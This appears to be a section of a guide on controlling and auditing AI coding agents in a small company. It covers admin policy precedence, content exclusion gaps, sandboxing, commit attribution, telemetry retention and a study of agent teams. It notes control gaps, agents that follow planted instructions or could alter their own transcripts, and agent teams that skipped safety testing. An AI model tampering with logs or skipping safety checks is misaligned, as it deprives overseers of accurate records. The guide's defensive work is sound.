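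Developers can't undo this by changing their own settings or using their own Claude or ChatGPT accounts. Since VS Code version 1.147, administrators have been able to permit either harness, which then runs without Copilot's managed controls on permissions, sandboxing, MCP servers and plugins.

Microsoft's default is sensible, because without it the administrator could believe that her limits applied to agents that ignored them. But it covers only the integrations in VS Code. A developer can still pick a Claude model in the Copilot harness, where Copilot's limits apply, and can presumably also start Claude Code in a terminal, outside those limits.

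### What administrators can enforce in each product

Claude Code has its own settings file, which is also called managed-settings.json. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* gives an example that would suit Larkspur well. The example blocks Claude from reading the secrets folder, turns off the mode that skips approvals, and makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from the repository and the developer. A repository can't override managed settings, although it can impose stricter values for a few security settings.

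Administrators can still accidentally disable a rule by setting another in a different place. They can deliver Claude Code's settings through Anthropic's web console, device-management software or a file on each machine. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores nearly everything in the others. Suppose Larkspur's administrator blocks the secrets folder in a file on every laptop, and a colleague later sets a default model in the web console. The console ranks higher, so Claude Code applies the default model and stops blocking the folder. It shows no warning, though its status command lists the sources it skipped. In version 2.1.242 and later, administrators can make it combine the sources instead.

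Copilot is safer in this respect, because a rule that blocks an action applies whichever managed source it comes from. It can also require approval each time the agent attempts an action such as pushing code, even if the developer approved it earlier. However, the administrator can let particular teams replace some settings. If a team replaces the sandbox settings, its version replaces the whole set, so any restriction the team doesn't copy is lost.

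Codex has an administrators' file, requirements.toml. *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*, a tool from the security company PromptArmor, generates policies for both Codex and Claude Code and describes them as enforced by administrators. Before relying on requirements.toml, a company should test it with a repository whose settings are meant to loosen the policy.

Cursor's team rules take precedence over project rules, but they are still text instructions, so a team rule that forbids access to the secrets folder works only if the model follows it.

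### Following a ban on Codex

Suppose the administrator bans Codex because the company hasn't approved OpenAI's terms. She turns it off for the whole enterprise on GitHub, and developers can no longer assign issues to it there. If each organisation within the company set its own policy instead, an employee who has Copilot through two of them would usually get the less restrictive policy, according to GitHub.

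Banning Codex in VS Code takes a separate step. If Copilot's managed settings apply, Codex is already off unless somebody has permitted it. If the company has no managed settings, the administrator has to block Codex in VS Code through device management. Neither measure stops Codex CLI from running in a terminal, so the administrator would also have to block that program on company machines.

The ban also doesn't cover OpenAI's models inside Copilot. If the company objects to sending code to an OpenAI model, and not just to the Codex harness, the administrator needs to restrict the models that Copilot offers too.

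The remaining gap is that a contractor can use Codex on his own laptop with his own ChatGPT account. If he copies the repository, runs Codex and pushes a branch under his own name, GitHub receives ordinary commits from someone with permission to make them. The company can forbid this in his contract, but none of its agent settings would detect it.

### Following a ban on the secrets folder

According to GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository*, a repository's administrator can use content exclusion to list paths that Copilot should ignore. If she adds the secrets folder, Copilot's code suggestions and chat stop using its contents. Copilot's code review also stops checking the folder, which slightly reduces protection.

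Support for content exclusions in agents arrived later and still has gaps. Copilot CLI and the Copilot app began to apply exclusions in September 2026, according to GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026). GitHub still lists Copilot's agent mode in VS Code and other editors as unsupported. VS Code's newer Copilot harness uses the same software as the CLI, so it may have gained support in September, but this needs testing. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* warned in about April 2026 that the cloud agent could read and change excluded files.

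The administrator has to check separately whether content exclusion applies to Claude and Codex on GitHub. GitHub's table of where each policy applies includes content exclusion, and it lists third-party agents apart from Copilot's cloud agent. On a laptop, the Copilot software fetches the exclusions from GitHub. Claude Code and Codex have their own settings, so a Copilot exclusion doesn't protect the folder from them.

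The administrator can add rules against reading the folder to both managed-settings.json files. These rules are stronger than content exclusion, but they may not stop a program started by the agent from opening the folder. Copilot's managed sandbox can deny such programs access to a path. GitHub recommends using full paths, which start from the top of the file system, so a single path won't cover both developers if one keeps the shop in Documents and the other on a second drive.

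Rules set on laptops also don't apply to agents that run on GitHub's computers. Settings in Anthropic's web console probably don't apply either, because Claude Code fetches them only when it connects directly to Anthropic with an eligible account, and Claude on GitHub comes through a Copilot subscription.

The administrator now has a content exclusion, two settings files, a sandbox path and several tests to repeat after updates, but she still hasn't covered the contractor's laptop. It would be simpler to move the payment keys into a secret store that the live shop can read and the agents can't. She would also have to replace the keys, because the old ones remain in the repository's history. An agent that ignored every rule about the folder would then find no working payment keys there or in the history.

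### One approved agent or limits beneath all of them

A company that allows only one agent has just one set of managed settings to maintain, one hook format and one harness to test. With several agents, a rule can fail every time a developer switches between them.

Under a single-agent policy, the approved agent can still follow a planted instruction, and the best models of summer 2026 often followed those that looked like ordinary project decisions. The policy also removes a second agent that might help with legitimate security work when the first mistakenly refuses. It depends on developers obeying it, and if they dislike the approved agent, some will use another where the company can't see it.

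The alternative is to put limits on things all the agents need: the branch their code has to enter, the credentials they use and the computer they run on.

Branch protection is a set of conditions that a change must meet before GitHub lets it into an important branch. Larkspur could require passing scans and approval from someone other than the person who asked the agent for the change. GitHub recommends human review for changes to instruction files, skills and MCP settings, and the same should apply to hooks. These conditions apply no matter which agent or person wrote the code.

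Branch protection rules can shut out an agent by accident. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) reports that Copilot's cloud agent couldn't work in repositories that require signed commits until April 2026, when it began to sign them. The announcement covers only Copilot, so a team should test Claude and Codex before requiring signed commits. The main weakness of branch protection is that by the time it blocks bad code, an agent may already have sent customer data to a stranger.

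Developers and agents could work with a test key that can't charge anyone and a GitHub token that covers only Larkspur's repository, which would limit what an agent could send. The token's permissions still apply in other products, where Copilot's policies don't. GitHub notes, for example, that its policy on MCP servers in Copilot doesn't control how Cursor or Claude uses GitHub's own MCP server.

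A sandbox limits where an agent can send data and what it can damage. The company could give developers a container with no live keys and a short list of approved addresses, and let them run any approved agent inside. A network limit around the whole container also covers MCP servers running inside it, which GitHub's firewall does not. The drawback is the extra work of approving new addresses, which developers will need for legitimate reasons. If approval takes a week, they will start working outside the container.

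These controls can't show whether the invoice code is correct, so someone still has to review it. But they are the better place to start because they keep working when a developer changes agents or a vendor changes a default. The company can then approve two or three agents and test each one properly, without relying on the approved list to keep the payment keys safe. The contractor with his own copy of Codex could still break the rules, but he would have only a test key to leak, and his code would need the same scans and approval as everyone else's.

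## Tracing one change to the agent that made it

Scans and approvals will sometimes let a bad change through, and someone then has to work out how. Suppose that on 5 October 2026 Maya, a developer at Larkspur, asks Claude Code to plan the invoice downloads. It saves the plan in the repository, with a note that the check on who owns each invoice can wait until testing. Her colleague Tom gives the plan to Codex, which writes the code, tests it with one customer and opens a pull request. Copilot reviews the code and suggests a clearer variable name. Maya assumes that Tom has tested everything and approves the merge. On 16 November, a customer reports that she can read other people's invoices.

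An investigator would want to know which agents and models were involved, what instructions and skills they had, what people approved, and who was responsible for the result. Records of these things are called an audit trail. Larkspur's audit trail is spread across two laptops, GitHub and the labs' servers, and after six weeks some of it is gone.

### What Git and GitHub keep

Git can show which commit last changed the faulty line, but it lists Tom as the author because Codex ran on his laptop and used his Git identity. *I made project memory portable between Claude Code and Codex* describes the same problem in a real project. On one day in July 2026, Claude Code ran one session and Codex ran the next, and both committed under the same person's name.

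A co-author line at the end of the commit message can identify the agent that made the change. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026 Claude Code added a line with the model's name by default and put "Generated with Claude Code" in its pull request descriptions. The unofficial guide *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) describes a similar line for Codex that contains only the product's name. Larkspur's investigator could therefore learn that Codex wrote the code, but not which model it ran.

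These lines are weak evidence because they are ordinary text. A developer can reword them or turn them off, and they can be wrong by accident. In the July case, some commits had the names of old models because the agents had picked them up from a template left over from an earlier session.

Turning the lines off can also disable other settings. VelvetShark, a personal blog, warns that versions of Claude Code before 2.1.281 reject the newest way of turning them off and ignore the whole settings file. If Tom made that change in Larkspur's shared settings file, colleagues with older versions would lose the secrets hook too.

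GitHub still has the pull request, with Copilot's comment and Maya's approval, but the enterprise's list of agent sessions covers only the last 24 hours. Companies that want to keep audit-log events long term have to stream them to storage elsewhere. GitHub also defines a session as work by Copilot's cloud agent or a custom version of it. Maya and Tom ran their agents on their own laptops, so GitHub has no record of those conversations.

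### Transcripts and telemetry

The best evidence of what Claude Code did would be its transcript, a file on Maya's laptop containing her messages and everything that passed through the agent's tools. According to Anthropic, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, so this one would have disappeared about 12 days before the customer complained. (If Maya had used Anthropic's desktop app, Claude Code would have kept the transcript by default.) Maya could also have deleted the transcript herself or told Claude Code not to write one. The file is plain text, so an agent with wide enough permissions could probably also alter it.

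Anthropic's copy wouldn't help either, because the company normally keeps data from Team, Enterprise and API customers for only 30 days, and Enterprise customers can arrange for it to keep none.

A company can have Claude Code send telemetry, a stream of event records, to a server it chooses so that it doesn't have to rely on laptops for them. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that this is off by default. Once an administrator turns on the events, they include the session, the model, the user's email address where available, and each decision to allow or refuse a tool. They also show whether a setting, a hook or a person made that decision, so an investigator can tell a person's approval from an automatic one.

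Claude Code records some of the most useful details only when extra settings are turned on. One setting adds the version of Claude Code. Another adds commands, the names of skills the agent opened, and the identifier of any commit it made. The commit identifier would link the faulty line to a session. A third setting adds the text of prompts.

The version matters because older versions don't load AGENTS.md by default. An investigator can get the October copy of AGENTS.md from Git, but that doesn't prove the agent loaded it. Another setting logs whole requests to the model, including its instructions. Those logs would show whether the agent loaded the file, but they would also collect a lot of private text.

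An administrator can lock the telemetry's destination through managed settings. Developers can still switch off the events unless the administrator locks that setting too.

| Record | Contents by default | How long it lasts | Who can change or remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git author | The name set in Git on that computer | As long as the commit | The developer, or anyone who can rewrite the branch |
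| Claude Code's co-author line | Agent and model | As long as the commit | The developer |
| Codex's co-author line | Agent only | As long as the commit | The developer |
| GitHub's session list | Copilot agent sessions | 24 hours | GitHub holds it |
| GitHub's audit log | Agent events | Long term only if streamed elsewhere | GitHub holds it, and the company controls any streamed copy |
| Claude Code's transcript | Messages, commands, file contents and output | 30 days | The developer |
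| Claude Code's telemetry | Nothing until someone turns it on | As long as the company keeps it | The company, and developers where settings aren't locked |
| Anthropic's servers | Session data | 30 days for commercial customers | Anthropic holds it |

These periods apply only to the products listed. Larkspur should find out where Codex and its other agents store their sessions, and for how long, before it needs them.

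### How well researchers can identify agents' work

Researchers have the same problem on a much larger scale. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the dataset from which Shanto and colleagues drew their sample of instruction files. The dataset covers 932,791 pull requests up to 1 August 2025, each labelled with one of five agents. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced a first release of 456,535 pull requests and explained how the researchers labelled them. They searched GitHub for marks that each agent tends to leave.

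| Agent | What the researchers searched for | Pull requests in the first release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | A branch name starting with "codex/" | 411,621 |
| Devin | Devin's own GitHub account as author | 24,893 |
| GitHub Copilot | A branch name starting with "copilot/", plus Copilot's user name | 16,531 |
| Cursor | A branch name starting with "cursor/" | 1,981 |
| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 1,509 |

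Devin's label is probably the most reliable, because it depends on an account and not on text anyone can type. The searches for Codex and Cursor miss work on branches with other names, and would include a person's own work if they named their branch "codex/invoices".

The Claude Code search seems especially likely to miss pull requests. As of June 2026, Anthropic's defaults put the co-author line in commits and the "Generated with Claude Code" line in the pull request's description. If the defaults were the same in 2025, the search would have missed many pull requests with normal descriptions. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) searched for the "Generated with" text and found 743 pull requests in projects with at least ten stars. That search misses pull requests if someone removed the line.

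Codex may well have produced far more pull requests than Claude Code, but it also left a mark that was easier to find, so the table doesn't show that developers used it 273 times as often.

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes broader evidence for the larger release, including labels added by agent platforms and information in commits. This might catch more cases, but it would still miss an agent that leaves no mark. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) still relied on branch names to select projects that use Codex, Copilot and Cursor.

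Missed cases can also distort comparisons between agents and people. For the first release, the researchers built a comparison group of 6,628 "human" pull requests by excluding those they had labelled as agents' work. Any agent work they missed could therefore end up in the human group and make the two groups look more alike than they are.

AIDev labels each pull request with only one agent. If Larkspur's pull request were in the dataset and Codex had named the branch in its usual way, the label would be "Codex". Claude's plan and Copilot's review wouldn't change the label.

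### Proposals for a common record

The best-known attempt at a shared format is Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), which appeared in January as a draft for comment. Each record lists the files that changed and, for each range of lines, whether a person, an AI or both wrote it. It can also include the model, the harness and its version, the commit, and a link to the conversation that produced the code. A fingerprint of the lines helps to find them if someone moves them.

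Most of this is optional. A valid record needs only a format version, an identifier, a time and a list of files. Larkspur's investigator would learn very little from the specification's minimal example, which has just a line range and the word "ai".

Agent Trace was designed to show where lines of code came from, which is only part of what Larkspur needs. Copilot wrote none of the faulty lines, so its failure to notice the problem has no obvious place in the record. The format also has no standard fields for instruction files, skills, approvals or the person responsible. Companies can add their own fields, but another company's tools may not be able to read them. The link to the conversation is useful only if someone has kept a copy.

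When developers tidy up a branch before merging it, Git often gives the commits new identifiers, so a record that points to an old identifier may no longer match anything in the project's history. Cursor lets the tools that adopt the format decide how to handle this and where to store the records.

Adoption seems to be at an early stage. The specification includes sample code for Cursor and Claude Code, and a small independent tool, *agent-trace CLI*, covers the same two agents. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks reported "early interest" from teams and put the format in its "Assess" category (Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026)).

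Other projects fill some of the gaps. *agentdiff* supports seven agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini, and adds a digital signature to each record. The signature can reveal whether someone tampered with the record later, but not whether it was wrong to begin with. A draft by Birkholz and Heldt (2026) combines the origin of the code with a replay of the session, including messages and tool calls. An investigator could learn much more from this, but it would require storing much more data.

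### A record that would be enough

Larkspur can understand its invoice problem without a full replay. The July case led to a short entry for each contributing agent, listing the agent, its model and effort setting, what it did, what it checked, and a link to the work. Anything that neither the current session nor a person can confirm is recorded as "unknown", so that an old model name isn't copied forward.

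The invented record below keeps most of those fields and adds the ones an investigator would need.

| | Plan | Code | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Claude Code 2.1.284 | Codex CLI 0.160.0 | Copilot code review, version unknown |
| Model | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Unknown |
| Requested by | Maya | Tom | Tom |
| Instruction files | AGENTS.md, imported by CLAUDE.md | AGENTS.md | Unknown |
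| Skills opened | None | None | Unknown |
| Approvals | None | Tom approved the PDF library | Maya approved the merge |
| Checks | None | Downloaded an invoice as one customer | Read the changed lines |
| Left undone | Check who owns the invoice | Nothing listed | Nothing listed |
| Work | Commit 3f9a1c | Commit b72e04 | Pull request 218 |

*Person responsible for the whole change: Maya*

The "left undone" row shows the cause. Claude postponed the ownership check, which then dropped off the list before anyone did it. The record also shows that neither Claude nor Codex opened Larkspur's security skill. Someone who read the record before the merge might have prevented the problem.

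Software should record the agent, version, model and approvals wherever it can, because an agent's account of its own work may be wrong. GitHub could be set to block pull requests that lack this record. An automatic check can confirm that the fields are filled in and that the commits exist, but a person still has to judge whether the tests were adequate.

### When everyone leaves the check to someone else

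Each of Larkspur's agents did its own part, without doing anything outrageous, and left the safety of the whole feature to someone else. Tom and Maya did the same. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found the same pattern among AI agents. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model.

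With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on another task, is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave.

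In the sepsis task, teams tested the finished program less often than the single agent did, so they noticed fewer problems, and they were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. Across all the models, the single agent's average advantage was 24.1 points, which fell to 3.9 when the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing. The AI model that labelled these behaviours knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The explanation also fitted the news task less well.

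Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible. Making one coder the safety lead helped more. The lead was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. In the sepsis task, this raised the average score by 26.4 points over the ordinary team. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15.2 points, but its effect varied between models. Combining the two raised it by 31.8 points and was the most dependable option, though on the news task it still left Opus 4.6 with a gap of 8 points.

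Srinivasan and colleagues studied teams of Claude models working on a task together, not a developer who switches between agents from different companies. Larkspur's problem could be milder because Maya and Tom remember some of what happened earlier, or worse because no manager coordinates the agents.

The remedy is easy enough to try anyway. Larkspur could write down what the invoice feature must never do, then have the last agent test the whole feature as two different customers, with permission to fix whatever fails. One person should also be responsible for the result. An extra review by a third agent is a poor substitute, yet many projects now rely on automated review. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites research which found that automated review had overtaken human review in projects that adopt coding agents.

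Putting a person's name on the record helps only if that person has time to review the work. The first AIDev paper mentions a developer who submitted 164 pull requests with agents in three days, after submitting 176 without them in three years. Nobody can carefully review that many changes in three days.

### How much to keep

Fuller logs would have helped the investigator, but they can also cause another incident by exposing secrets. If Claude Code reads Larkspur's payment keys or runs a command that prints them, the transcript will contain them unencrypted. If the company also sends the details of every command to a central server, the keys may end up there too, where more people can reach them and they may stay for years.

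The logs also reveal a lot about employees. Claude Code's telemetry can include the developer's email address and the time they spend actively typing and reading. A manager could use this data to rank employees by activity, which might lead some of them to use unmonitored agents.

Larkspur could keep the short record permanently, since it contains no prompts or command output, and keep full transcripts for a limited time, with only one or two people able to read them. When something goes wrong, they can save the relevant transcripts before the software deletes them. Thirty days is rather short for this, because a fault can take longer to surface. Harm from a planted instruction can also take longer, and the instruction's source may be gone by then.

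Once the payment keys are out of the repository and agents can't read other files with passwords, Claude Code's transcripts will contain fewer secrets. An administrator can then extend the retention period to 90 days at reasonable risk. With that setting, Maya's transcript would still have existed when the customer complained.
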